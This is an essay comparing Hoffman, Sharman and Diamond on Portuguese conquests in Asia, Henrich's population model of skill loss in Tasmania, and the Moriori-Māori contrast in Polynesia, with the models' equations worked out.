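When Vasco da Gama reached India in 1498, his crew carried no disease that was new to the people there. Smallpox and measles had circulated around the Indian Ocean for centuries, and the local fevers were more dangerous to the Portuguese than to the residents. Even so, Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's outposts in Asia from 1509 to 1515, took control of three of the ocean's main ports with forces of at most a few thousand men. He failed at a fourth, and Portugal never conquered much of the Indian interior.

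### Hormuz, Goa, Malacca and Aden

Hormuz stood on a barren island at the mouth of the Persian Gulf and depended on boats for food and water. Albuquerque arrived in September 1507 with six ships and 460 men. The defenders are usually said to have had 400 vessels and 30,000 men, figures that are impossible to check. Most of the vessels were small, and Albuquerque's cannon broke up the fleet. The boy king's minister agreed to pay tribute and let Albuquerque build a fort. Several Portuguese captains then deserted because they preferred raiding merchant ships to working on the fort, and Albuquerque had to leave. He came back in 1515 with a larger fleet, ordered the killing of the man who controlled the king, and finished the fort. The king kept his throne under Portuguese protection.

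Goa belonged to Bijapur, a large Muslim sultanate in southern India. Timoji, a Hindu privateer with about 2,000 men, persuaded Albuquerque to attack Goa, and they entered the city almost unopposed in February 1510. A Bijapur army drove them out in May. Albuquerque returned in November with 34 ships and 1,680 Portuguese, stormed the city, and ordered his men to kill its Muslim residents. Bijapur's troops still held a fort at the edge of the island of Goa, and he needed two more years to take it.

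In 1511 Afonso de Albuquerque attacked Malacca with roughly 1,200 men. The city controlled the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea. The sultan had guns and war elephants, but he had quarrelled with Chinese merchants in the port, who lent the Portuguese vessels for the landing. Malacca fell in August. The sultan escaped, and his family went on attacking the city for decades from a new capital nearby.

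In March 1513, Albuquerque attacked Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, with 1,700 Portuguese and 800 men from India's Malabar coast. The city had high walls, and its governor stayed inside them. The attackers' ladders broke under the men's weight, and Albuquerque withdrew after losing at least a hundred men. Without Aden, the Portuguese could not close the Red Sea, and by mid-century merchants were again sending large quantities of pepper through it to Egypt.

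The captured ports were profitable because the Portuguese also controlled the sea between them, which did not require governing farmland. They made merchants buy passes, seized ships that sailed without them, and required pass holders to pay duties at a Portuguese port.

According to Macmillan's *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce*, the Portuguese took nearly all their main bases by force from small and weak states. Hormuz fits this description well. Bijapur was neither small nor weak, but its sultan died at about this time, leaving a child as heir, and the inland empire of Vijayanagara was a powerful enemy. The exception was Macao, on the coast of China, which the Portuguese obtained through bribery and negotiation after Chinese fleets had beaten them in 1521 and 1522.

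The Portuguese had no comparable advantage on land. Goa's defenders had about 200 cannon in 1510. The historian Roger Lee de Jesus argues that claims of Portuguese superiority usually rest on naval gunnery and neglect land warfare. Whatever advantage the Portuguese had in western India did not let them take large territories, according to Resenha Crítica's *The First World Empire*, a review of a book to which de Jesus contributed.

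The Portuguese came closest to an inland conquest in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, where they ruled much of the lowlands by 1600 with the help of local soldiers. But the highland kingdom of Kandy destroyed Portuguese armies in 1594 and 1630, after many of the local soldiers in them changed sides. Portuguese crews could take a port mostly by themselves, but they needed local allies to conquer an inland kingdom, as the Spanish had in Mexico.

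### Hoffman's contest model

The economic historian Philip Hoffman attributes much of Europe's success at conquest to gunpowder, which he told Caltech Magazine lets a few people exercise a lot of influence. Armed ships could prey on trade far from home, and a small garrison could hold a European-style fortress that supplied the ships with water, food and repairs. In 1570, for example, Bijapur besieged Portuguese Goa with an army that Portuguese sources put at 100,000. The garrison began with 650 soldiers and 3,000 militia, received more men by sea, and held out for almost a year until the siege ended.

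Hoffman (2012), in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, asks why Europeans came to lead in gunpowder technology, which began in China and was used with skill by armies across Eurasia. He argues that the amount rulers spent on war mattered more than how often they fought. The usual explanation is that constant war forced European states to improve their weapons. Hoffman objects that eighteenth-century India also had constant war and a busy arms market, yet most of its new weapons and tactics came from Europe.

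European kings had unusual reasons to spend on war. They enjoyed the glory of victory while their subjects bore most of the cost, and between 1500 and 1790 no major monarch lost his throne because he lost a foreign war. The major powers spent 40 to 80 percent of their budgets directly on their armies and navies.

In Hoffman's model, two rulers can compete for a prize worth P, such as territory or glory. A ruler who chooses to fight pays a fixed cost b to set up an army, a navy and a tax system. He then chooses his effort z, meaning the resources he mobilises. Each unit has a political cost c, because subjects resist taxes and nobles want to keep the revenue. His chance of winning equals his share of the total effort, so ruler 1 can expect to gain:

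P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

He keeps adding effort until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to his expected winnings. For ruler 1 this happens when P × z₂/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₁, and for ruler 2 when P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₂. Adding the two equations and rearranging gives the total effort:

z₁ + z₂ = P/(c₁ + c₂)

Here are three cases with a prize of 100:

| Unit costs of the two rulers | Total effort | Chances of winning | Expected gains before fixed costs |
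|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50 | 50% and 50% | 25 and 25 |
| 1 and 4 | 20 | 80% and 20% | 64 and 4 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 50% and 50% | 25 and 25 |

Suppose the fixed cost, b, is 10. When both rulers have a unit cost of 1, each still expects to gain 15, so they fight. With unit costs of 1 and 4, the weaker ruler would lose 6 on average, so he stays out. The stronger ruler takes the prize, and neither spends anything on fighting. In general, both rulers fight only if the prize, P, is at least b(1 + c₂/c₁)², where c₁ and c₂ are their unit costs and ruler 2 has the higher one. When both have a unit cost of 5, they are as willing to fight as when both have a unit cost of 1, but they mobilise only a fifth as much. Hoffman thinks India was like this. Its rulers struggled to collect taxes from local elites, and family disputes over the throne made victory worth less.

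In the model, weapons improve because armies learn from what works in battle. Each unit of effort brings another chance of finding an improvement. If that chance were 1 percent, 50 units would give about a 40 percent chance of at least one improvement, while 10 units would give about 10 percent. The next pair of rulers can copy whatever the last pair learned. The same reasoning could apply to other races for a single prize, possibly including competition among AI developers.

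In practice, rulers also have to fight mainly with guns and be able to get the latest ones cheaply. China was at war with foreign enemies 56 percent of the time between 1500 and 1799, but only 3 percent excluding wars against nomads. Guns were of little use against horsemen who had no cities to besiege and could ride away across the steppe. Chinese armies relied on mounted archers, whose methods were more than two thousand years old and had little room for improvement.

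Japanese warlords adopted guns after 1543 and developed volley fire, in which musketeers take turns to shoot and reload, about twenty years before Europeans did. The Tokugawa family unified the country in the early seventeenth century. The shogun then had nobody left to fight at home, and invading overseas would have required an expensive navy, so such innovations stopped.

### How well the model fits

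European figures support Hoffman's emphasis on spending. The main European powers were at war 71 percent of the time in the second half of the sixteenth century and 29 percent in the second half of the eighteenth, yet England's taxes rose from about 10 grams of silver per person in 1578 to 180 in 1776. In 1776 France collected 61 grams per person and China's central government 7. Between 1588 and 1680 the English navy's firepower, relative to the labour and capital it used, grew by 0.4 percent a year. Hoffman says productivity in the main parts of pre-industrial economies typically grew by 0.1 percent a year or less.

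The evidence from Asia is less exact. Nobody can directly observe how politically difficult it was for rulers to raise resources, so Hoffman infers it mainly from taxes. But he acknowledges that low taxes could also mean that the prize was small or that the enemy was different. For India, his most important case against the usual explanation, he has no tax figures and relies on historians' descriptions of rulers who struggled to control local revenue.

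Hoffman's model also explains the eighteenth century better than it explains Albuquerque's conquests. Albuquerque took his ports before most of the improvements Hoffman measures, although Hoffman's data on falling weapons prices start in the late fourteenth century. Portugal isn't among the main powers in Hoffman's figures on war, and it fought no major war in Europe between 1479 and 1580. It could still benefit from other countries' wars by buying their guns and hiring German and Flemish gunners, which fits the model's assumption that good weapons spread quickly within Europe.

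### Sharman's alternative

Sharman attributes European expansion to local allies and deference to strong states, and disputes the importance of European weapons. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), he denies that Europeans had any general military superiority before industrialisation. According to the publisher's summary at London Review Bookshop, he argues that they controlled the sea by default because rulers who depended on land cared little about it. One local ally, the ruler of Cochin on the Malabar coast, let the Portuguese build a fort in 1503 because he wanted their help against neighbouring Calicut.

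Sharman points out that small groups of semi-private adventurers carried out most of the expansion, without the large state-funded armies used in Europe's own wars. Portugal and the Habsburgs did send such armies to North Africa, but they failed there, according to Asian Review of Books. Those failures are good evidence against a general European military superiority, because the Europeans were close to home and had plenty of men. European-style walls also failed to save Portuguese Mombasa, which the Omanis captured in 1698.

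Local rulers' indifference to the sea explains less of Portugal's success than Sharman suggests. Mamluk Egypt, Gujarat and Calicut cared enough to send a combined fleet against the Portuguese at Diu in 1509, and they lost. With 460 men, Albuquerque forced the rich port of Hormuz to pay tribute, which he could hardly have done if his ships had been no better than the defenders'. The Portuguese could lead at sea for a time without being superior overall, and the Omanis later narrowed that lead, partly by capturing Portuguese ships.

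Hoffman's model can also explain some of the indifference. An inland ruler who lived on land taxes would gain little from controlling the sea. If that control was worth 5 to him and a fleet cost 10, it made sense to stay out, however good the ships he could have built. The Portuguese then faced fewer rivals at sea than the size of Asian states would suggest.

Hoffman notes that Europeans had conquered about 35 percent of the globe by 1800, but this is poor evidence for the power of guns alone because much of that land was in the Americas. According to StrategyPage, Sharman considers disease more decisive than military skill in the Americas and says that disease hindered Europeans in Africa and Asia. Ships and guns explain well how the Portuguese took and kept ports, but they explain the conquest of Mexico or Peru much less well.

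### Why Europe stayed divided

Hoffman's contest needs rivals of similar strength, and he takes Europe's political division as given. The simulation that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues built to test Diamond's explanation of this division shows how geography could have caused it. It divides the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each 28 kilometres in radius, about a day's walk. Every hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BC, and the simulation runs to AD 1500 in five-year steps. More fertile hexagons get into more wars. When states i and j fight over a hexagon, the chance that i takes it is:

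Yᵢ/(Yᵢ + Yⱼ) × 1/(1 + difficulty)

Y is the farm output of all the land a state controls. Difficulty is zero on flat, temperate land and about two in very rugged country. A state with three times its rival's output therefore wins a flat hexagon 75 percent of the time but a very rugged one only 25 percent. Border areas can also break away, especially from large states.

The team measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region and adding up the squares. A region held by one state scores 1, and a region split equally among five scores 0.2. Over 30 simulations, China's average score passed 0.5 by about AD 500 and approached 1 by 1500, while Europe's stayed around 0.2.

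Hoffman objected that China is more mountainous than Europe. About a third of China's historic farming regions lie above 1,000 metres, compared with 6 percent of Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reply that where the mountains lie matters more. Mountains separate Spain and Italy from France, but China's are mostly to the south and west of a large, fertile northern plain, and a state that united the plain could overpower the rest. China and Europe unified at a similar pace only when the researchers removed both the physical obstacles and the differences in farmland from their model.

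The model at first did badly outside Eurasia, producing several large states in sub-Saharan Africa, and empires in Argentina and the eastern United States instead of Mexico and Peru. The results improved after the team allowed for tropical disease, a later start to African state-building, the slow spread of maize, and seabird droppings used as fertiliser in Peru. These changes are reasonable, but the team made them knowing which states had formed, so the better fit is weak evidence for the model outside Eurasia.

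For Europe and China, the simulation supports part of Diamond's argument. Geography made several states of similar size more likely in Europe, which is one of the conditions for Hoffman's contest. Geography also put Western Europe far from the steppe, which spared its rulers from wars against nomads. But it doesn't explain as easily why Britain could tax its people so heavily. Many historians credit Parliament, whose consent made taxes easier to collect and loans safer for lenders, so institutions probably contributed too.

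Hoffman suggests that China might have stayed divided and kept improving its guns if the Mongols had not conquered it in the thirteenth century. The simulation makes lasting division look unlikely, because China reunited after each collapse. But the contest would not have needed permanent division. China was united for only 1,142 of the 2,132 years between 221 BC and 1911, and the earliest known guns date from a divided period, when the Song, the Jin and the Mongols were fighting over the country.

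## Population size and lost technology in Tasmania before contact

In Hoffman's model of war, each new pair of rulers can copy everything the last pair learned about weapons. The archaeology of Tasmania suggests that people sometimes lose what earlier generations knew. The ancestors of the Aboriginal Tasmanians (palawa) walked there from mainland Australia at least 34,000 years ago. Between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, at the end of the last ice age, the sea rose over the land they had crossed and left them on an island about four-fifths the size of Ireland, some 200 kilometres from the mainland. As far as anyone knows, no outsider reached them until the Dutch commander Abel Tasman landed briefly in 1642.

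Europeans who later described Tasmanian life recorded only about 24 kinds of tool. Men hunted and fought with one-piece wooden spears, stones and throwing clubs. People on the mainland had nearly all of these tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and axes with handles. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that isolation explains much of the difference, because a few thousand people are too few to maintain difficult skills.

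Tasmanians once made bone tools and ate fish, but later stopped doing both. At Rocky Cape, on the north-west coast, the archaeologist Rhys Jones found one bone tool for every three stone ones in layers about 7,000 years old. In layers about 4,000 years old there was one for every fifteen, and by about 3,500 years ago there were none. Fish supplied roughly a fifth of people's meat between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, but fish bones disappear from sites all over the island by 3,800 years ago. When Europeans later offered the Tasmanians fish, they refused it with disgust. Yet over the period when bone tools and fish disappeared, the Tasmanians' stone tools became smaller and finer, and the stone came from further away.

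Henrich rejects Jones's idea of a "slow strangulation of the mind". He assumes that people everywhere have the same mental abilities, so any difference in technology must come from how many others they can learn from.

### How a small population could lose a skill

Cumulative cultural evolution is the build-up of skills and tools over generations beyond what one person could invent. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools and four kinds of wood. Hardly anyone could work out this process alone, so each generation had to learn it from the last, and learners make mistakes.

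In Henrich's model, N people have different levels of some skill, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best of them. Most do worse than the expert, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The parameter α is how far the most common result falls below the expert's level, and β measures how widely the results vary.

In a larger group, the best person is likely to be further ahead of everyone else. With the distribution Henrich uses, the expert's expected lead over the average person is β ln N. The average copy then falls short of the expert by α − 0.577β. This is slightly less than α, because a few very good results pull the average above the most common one. Subtracting the shortfall from the lead gives the change in average skill per generation:

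change = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Average skill holds steady when this equals zero. That happens when ln N = α/β − 0.577, so the smallest number of learners who can maintain the skill is:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to pass on. The table shows the threshold for three skills and the change per generation (in units of β) for a large group and a small one.

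| α/β | Learners needed | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 620 | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.74 |

If a population shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800, people keep improving at the easiest skill but get steadily worse at the one of middle difficulty. This could explain why Tasmanians' stone tools improved while they stopped making other things. Each extra point of difficulty multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7, so keeping even slightly harder skills would take a much larger society.

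Variety among learners also matters in the model. If β is close to zero, they all make the same attempt and none surpasses the expert. A thousand such learners, or a thousand identical copies of an AI system, would then do no better than one.

To apply the model to Tasmania, Henrich started with Jones's estimate of about 4,000 people. He assumed that men and women learned different skills, left out children and then older adults, and arrived at about 800 learners. But the starting figure is uncertain. In *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)*, Byard and Maxwell-Stewart (2024) found earlier estimates ranging from 800 to 20,000. They worked backwards from the number of survivors in 1831 and calculated a population of between 3,848 and 12,106. Henrich's method would reduce that to between about 770 and 2,420 learners. A skill with a ratio of 8 would disappear at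 the lower figure and survive at the higher one.

Nobody had measured α or β for any real tool when Henrich published, and he hoped experiments would do so. The model shows that a population of this size could lose useful skills, but not that Tasmanians did. The dates add little evidence. People went on catching fish for some 6,000 years after the sea cut them off, which is compatible with slow forgetting, but the model doesn't predict how long a loss should take.

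### Whether Tasmanians lost these skills

Archaeologists have other explanations for the missing fish. According to Henrich, Harry Allen argued that Tasmanians gave up fishing because seals and seabirds were a better source of food. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart's account of the diet gives this some support. Marsupial meat is lean, so people got most of their fat from the coast, including seals, seabirds and stranded whales. Many inshore fish are lean too. Ronald Vanderwal similarly suggested that the grease and ochre Tasmanians spread on their skin protected them from the weather better than clothes did.

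Henrich replies that other people in cold, wet places did not make these choices. Tierra del Fuego is further south than Tasmania, and its people also lived on seals, birds and shellfish. But they fished with lines, nets and barbed spears, and wore sewn capes and moccasins as well as grease. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. This comparison is good evidence against the claim that a harsh coast makes fishing or clothing pointless, but it cannot rule out every local reason for giving up fish.

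A food taboo is another possible explanation. Some Tasmanians refused fish that Europeans had already caught, which they could have eaten without knowing how to fish. Their disgust suggests that they did not think of fish as food. This attitude could have led people to stop fishing, or it could have developed after they forgot how.

Everett Bassett doubted that Tasmanians had ever fished. He suggested that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals that people butchered there. Henrich objects that later layers still contain seal bones but no fish bones. He adds that his argument doesn't depend on fishing, because it would be just as puzzling if Tasmanians had never fished.

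But it matters which tools Tasmanians lost and which they never had. The oldest known boomerangs, from Wyrie Swamp in South Australia, are about 10,000 years old, so boomerangs may not have reached Tasmania before rising seas cut it off. Dogs came to the mainland by boat several thousand years after that, and Tasmanians had none until Europeans brought them. In such cases isolation kept people from getting something new rather than making them forget something they knew.

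Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, say that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on a rough surface. After Tasmanians stopped making them, they still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and made bark canoes, all of which were harder. If they could pass on those skills, it is hard to see why a shortage of experts would have made them lose bone points.

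This is the best objection to Henrich's account of Tasmania. Part of the disagreement is about how good the surviving technology was. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull while swimming beside them. He also thinks people had used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing. If so, they may have lost a harder skill along with an easy one. That is plausible, but there is little direct evidence because skins and stitching seldom survive for thousands of years.

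Even a real decline in skill may not lead people to abandon a tool. In the equation, a skill below the threshold keeps getting worse, and Henrich adds the assumption that people eventually settle for something easier to copy. Vaesen and colleagues point out that people could instead practise more, accept a smaller catch, or rely on other foods. However, some tools stop working when one part is missing. A bow is useless to people who have forgotten how to make a bowstring, but a sharpened bone depends much less on any single part.

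### Evidence from islands and laboratories

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island societies at about the time Europeans arrived, counting the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef had one working part and a baited bamboo crab trap had 16, according to the science writer Matt Ridley.

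Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, and Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but less than six times as many kinds of tools, which is roughly what one would expect if each additional person adds less than the last.

The comparison suits the question well because all ten societies fished in warm seas and the ocean limited contact between them. But ten is a small sample, and Hawaii is far larger than the rest. There are also clear exceptions, such as Yap, which had 43 kinds of tool with fewer than 5,000 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 kinds with about 8,000 people.

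In a laboratory experiment published in 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students first watched demonstrations of how to draw an arrowhead, which was simple and earned little, and a fishing net, which was complicated and earned more. After each attempt, they could see how well the others in their group had done and copy any of them. Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* reported that larger groups improved the designs more often. Small groups were more likely to lose the ability to make the net and fall back on the arrowhead.

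Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. In their reply, Derex, Beugin and colleagues distinguished individual performance from group performance. A group of sixteen is more likely than a pair to include someone who can make the net, even if its average member is no better at it. Group performance is the right measure of whether a society keeps a skill. But Henrich's equation is about average skill, so a result that holds only for whole groups supports his conclusion better than it supports his model.

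Other experiments varied how many people's work each learner could see. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi had 80 people work on jigsaw puzzles in a series of turns. Some saw one partly finished puzzle from the previous turn, and others saw three. Progress increased from one turn to the next only among those who saw three. An earlier experiment with paper aeroplanes, by Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen, found no benefit from larger groups. Henrich and his colleagues think the task was probably too easy to show one. That would fit the model, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

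These experiments make the mechanism believable, but their participants could see one another's scores and finished within a few hours. People in a real society may not know who is most skilled, and that person may live far away or refuse to teach them.

### Environmental risk and the number of teachers

The anthropologist Dwight Read thinks the environment explains toolkits better than population size does. Where food is scarce for part of the year, or prey can easily escape, a failed hunt may be disastrous, so people have good reason to make elaborate, specialised tools. In milder places a simple spear may be enough. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, Read used data from Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania to argue against Henrich's model. A later paper, *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020), claims that all the data on hunter-gatherers' tools support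 the risk explanation, and that the population model requires implausibly high levels of skill.

Read's explanation fits Arctic hunters well, since they were few and had some of the most complicated tools of any foragers, but it fits Tasmania less well. Henrich cites a comparison of 23 foraging societies by Wendell Oswalt, who counted the parts of their food-getting tools. Among the six societies in temperate climates, the next simplest toolkit scored more than twice as high as Tasmania's. Of all 23 societies, only the Tiwi scored as low as the Tasmanians. The Tiwi numbered about 5,500, lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. Henrich counts them as support for his theory, but they lived in the tropics, where Read would also expect simple tools.

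Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Only two found that larger populations had more complex technology: Kline and Boyd's, and one of 45 small-scale societies that produced their own food. Four of the other six found that only environmental risk mattered. Even those two results have another possible explanation. Larger societies often have specialists, and a full-time canoe builder gets more practice than someone who also has to fish and hunt.

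Later that year, Henrich, Boyd and seven colleagues objected in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the unfavourable studies had counted the wrong people. The relevant number is how many people exchange information, which can be very different from the number in a census. A band of fifty hunters that regularly meets its neighbours can learn from thousands of people. A large population may work like many small ones if it is scattered across valleys whose inhabitants never meet.

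That is a reasonable distinction, but it makes the theory harder to disprove. If a small society has elaborate tools, one can always suppose that it had plenty of contact with others. Testing the theory requires cases in which somebody has measured contact separately. Kline and Boyd did this roughly by classifying contact with other islands as low or high, according to RDocumentation's description of their data. When I fitted a simple regression to their figures, four of the five high-contact societies had more kinds of tool than it predicted from their population, and four of the five low-contact ones had fewer. Henrich would expect this pattern, though with so few societies it could easily be chance.

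Tasmania is useful for the same reason. Nobody crossed the strait for about 10,000 years, so the number of people who could learn from one another can't have exceeded the island's population. Yet Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania out of their reply, saying that they would deal with it in a separate paper and that little in the theory depended on one example. The evidence from elsewhere gives some support to the second point, but it doesn't answer the objection about bone points.

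The two sides also disagree about how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues say that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that population size has no effect in the model if children learn only from their parents. Henrich and colleagues answer that people often learn first from their parents and later copy someone more skilled. The Aka of Central Africa, for example, told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, but boys learned to hunt elephants from great hunters.

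Henrich had allowed for this in 2004. If people copy the best person for a share p of their learning and a parent for the rest, his equation becomes:

change = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Skills then change more slowly, but the threshold stays the same, only because the equation implies that children who copy their parents lose nothing on average. If they lost as much as those who copy the expert, the change would be −α + β(0.577 + p ln N). If half of learning came from parents, a skill with a ratio of 8 would need about 2.8 million learners instead of 1,670. No foraging society was that large, so if the model is roughly right, children must learn from their parents quite accurately. Henrich's claim that even a lot of parental teaching makes little difference is therefore less secure than it appears from the equation.

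### From Tasmania to the continents

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, applied similar reasoning to the whole world. One person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so an invention can benefit everybody who hears about it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, technology improves faster in a larger population. Before modern times, better technology mostly allowed more people to live on the same land. In simplified form:

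growth rate of technology = a × population

growth rate of population = b × growth rate of technology

Together these imply that a population's growth rate should be proportional to its size. Kremer found that this was true of the world for most of history.

Kremer also compared places that the rising seas had separated. They had been in contact before, so they should have started with broadly similar technology, but the larger ones could support more inventors. By 1500 they ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas with their farms and cities, mainland Australia, Tasmania, and finally Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres. Flinders Island's people died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them, according to the passage from Kremer in Collins's *More people, more ideas*.

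Kremer suggests that technology may have regressed on Flinders Island, but a group that small could also have died out in a drought, or because too few children survived. His list of what the Tasmanians lacked includes the ability to make fire, which historians dispute. His ranking also covers only five places, and larger land masses differ in more than population. Diamond's counts of large-seeded grasses and large mammals put Eurasia first, the Americas second and Australia third, so Kremer's comparison can't show whether population or useful species made the difference. Tasmania and mainland Australia are easier to compare in this respect because nobody farmed in either place.

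The two explanations complement each other. Good crops and animals feed more people, and more people produce more inventions. Contact then determines how many people can use each invention, so a continent's east–west axis would help if it made travel easier. Diamond himself wrote in Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* that isolation contributed to the different rates of technological development in Australia, the Americas and Eurasia.

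A large population is not enough for technology to advance. New Guinea had far more people than Tasmania, but mountains and forests divided them into hundreds of language groups. That may have slowed the spread of inventions, in addition to the handicaps Diamond lists.

Differences in technology between continents help explain why Europeans had ships and guns when they reached Australia. The smaller difference between Tasmania and the mainland had much less effect on what happened after they arrived. Mainland Aboriginal people still had boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers, but British settlers took most of their land too.

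## Polynesian islands as natural experiments

Tasmania and mainland Australia had been apart for about 10,000 years when Europeans reached them, so other causes had a long, unrecorded time to act. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Diamond compares two peoples who had been apart for only a few centuries. Polynesians settled New Zealand in about the thirteenth century and became the Māori. Some of their descendants probably sailed on to the Chatham Islands, 767 kilometres to the south-east, and became the Moriori.

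In Te Ara, New Zealand's online encyclopedia, Davis and Solomon date that second voyage to about 1500. Kūmara, the sweet potato that Māori farmed, did not grow in the Chathams. In Moriori tradition, an early voyager named Kahu planted some, but it failed and he went home. The people who stayed lived mainly on seals, fish and seabirds. They never numbered more than about 2,000, and they chose chiefs for skills such as fishing or catching birds. On New Zealand's warmer North Island, Māori farmed, built fortified villages and often fought one another. Estimates of their numbers start at about 100,000.

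Diamond explains the contrast much as he explains the differences between continents: foragers on small, cold islands had no farming surplus to support craftsmen and warriors. The comparison helps his argument because both peoples had the same ancestors, so inborn ability can't explain the difference.

### The invasion of 1835

In late 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, crossed to the Chathams on a European ship. Many arrived weak from the overcrowded voyage, and the Moriori nursed them back to health. The newcomers then walked across the land to claim it and began killing the Moriori.

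About a thousand Moriori men met to decide what to do. The younger men wanted to fight, since the Moriori outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders prevailed, arguing that Nunuku's Law, which forbade killing, was a covenant with their gods. The invaders killed about 300 people and enslaved hundreds more. Moriori elders later recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, and only 101 Moriori were alive in 1862. Ignoring births, these figures imply a population of about 1,660 in 1835 and a 94 percent loss. The first killings account for less than a fifth of the deaths. Captors killed others later, and many people died of European diseases or of what the Moriori called *kongenge*, despair.

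Diamond considers the result easy to predict, because farmers with better weapons and long experience of war had attacked a small group of foragers who had neither. But the Moriori outnumbered the invaders, many of whom were ill at one point, and Moriori law kept them from using either advantage. They might still have lost to muskets, but if they had defeated the attackers on the beach, the attackers would have been 767 kilometres from help.

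Diamond attributes the law to the environment too. He suggests that a small population with nowhere else to go had to learn to live in peace. The tradition offers some support, since Nunuku is said to have proclaimed the law after a war on the islands. But it also places him 24 generations before 1835, or roughly 600 years, well before the date researchers now give for the settlement. Nobody can therefore say how soon the islanders gave up war, or how much the environment contributed.

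European trade had also changed both societies by 1835. Māori had no known contact with the Chathams until some of them joined the crews of European sealing ships and brought home news of the islands. Some Māori also planned to invade Samoa and Norfolk Island but could not get a ship, according to a passage by the historian Michael King reproduced in the blog post *Michael King (NZ historian)* (2021). Samoa would have been a more informative test, because its people were Polynesian farmers with their own warriors.

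The muskets came from Europeans as well. Māori tribes that got them early had attacked tribes that had none, and these wars had helped drive the two invading tribes out of their land in Taranaki, on the North Island's west coast. Meanwhile, English sealers had destroyed the seal colony that gave the Moriori most of their food and clothing.

Europeans had also brought the potato, which grew in the Chathams although kūmara did not. Richards's *Chatham Islands* describes how the invaders used Moriori slaves to grow large quantities of potatoes and other vegetables, and sold produce to whalers and as far away as the Australian goldfields. The potato had removed the obstacle to farming on which Diamond's comparison depends, and it made both the land and its people more valuable to an invader.

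The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for Diamond's account of how the two societies came to differ than for his account of the invasion. New Zealand's farmland helps explain why Māori were numerous and used to war, but they had not gone to the Chathams in the three centuries before European ships arrived.

### Kirch's three island groups

In *Natural Experiments of History* (2010), which Diamond edited with James Robinson, the archaeologist Patrick Kirch compared Mangaia in the Cook Islands, the Marquesas and Hawai'i. All three were settled from the same part of Polynesia, and Kirch used languages and archaeology to work out what the settlers had brought with them. For example, the Māori *ariki* and the Hawaiian *ali'i* come from the same ancestral word for a chief, so the settlers already had chiefs of some kind. The Moriori word, *ieriki*, has the same origin, which suggests that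 the Moriori once had a more typical Polynesian chiefdom and later changed it.

Hawai'i had by far the most farmland, in irrigated valleys and on large dry slopes. Its population grew into the hundreds of thousands, and its chiefs became kings who claimed descent from gods and controlled the land through appointed managers. In the Marquesas, steep ridges separated the valleys and droughts ruined harvests. People stored fermented breadfruit in pits, rival valleys raided one another, and chiefs lost influence to warriors and priests. On Mangaia, groups fought over a few patches of irrigated taro land, and the winning war leader divided the land among his supporters.

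Mangaia counts against the idea that small, isolated islands make people peaceful. It covers 52 square kilometres, compared with more than 900 for the Chathams, and its people were often at war. Perhaps Mangaians fought because they had irrigated land worth seizing, while the Moriori of the Chathams lived on seals and birds that nobody could easily fence off. Or perhaps only the Moriori had a persuasive leader, but two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

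### What a natural experiment needs

A good natural experiment needs cases that started out alike and later differed in the factor of interest. The outcome must not have caused that difference, and the cases should not have influenced one another.

Polynesia meets these conditions unusually well. The Moriori did not cause the Chathams' cold climate, whereas a rich country may have good courts partly because it is rich. But the settlers may have differed from the start. Moriori tradition says that some of their ancestors left their homeland to escape a war, and that before Moe, another leader, sailed, his grandfather told him to stop killing and live in peace. If people who disliked fighting were more likely to leave, some of the contrast with Māori began before anyone reached the islands. These stories date from long after the voyages, so they only raise the possibility.

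Shared ancestry also limits how far the findings apply. Kirch can show what happened when people who already had chiefs, taro and canoes settled different islands. People with other customs might have responded differently to the same land.

### Galton's problem

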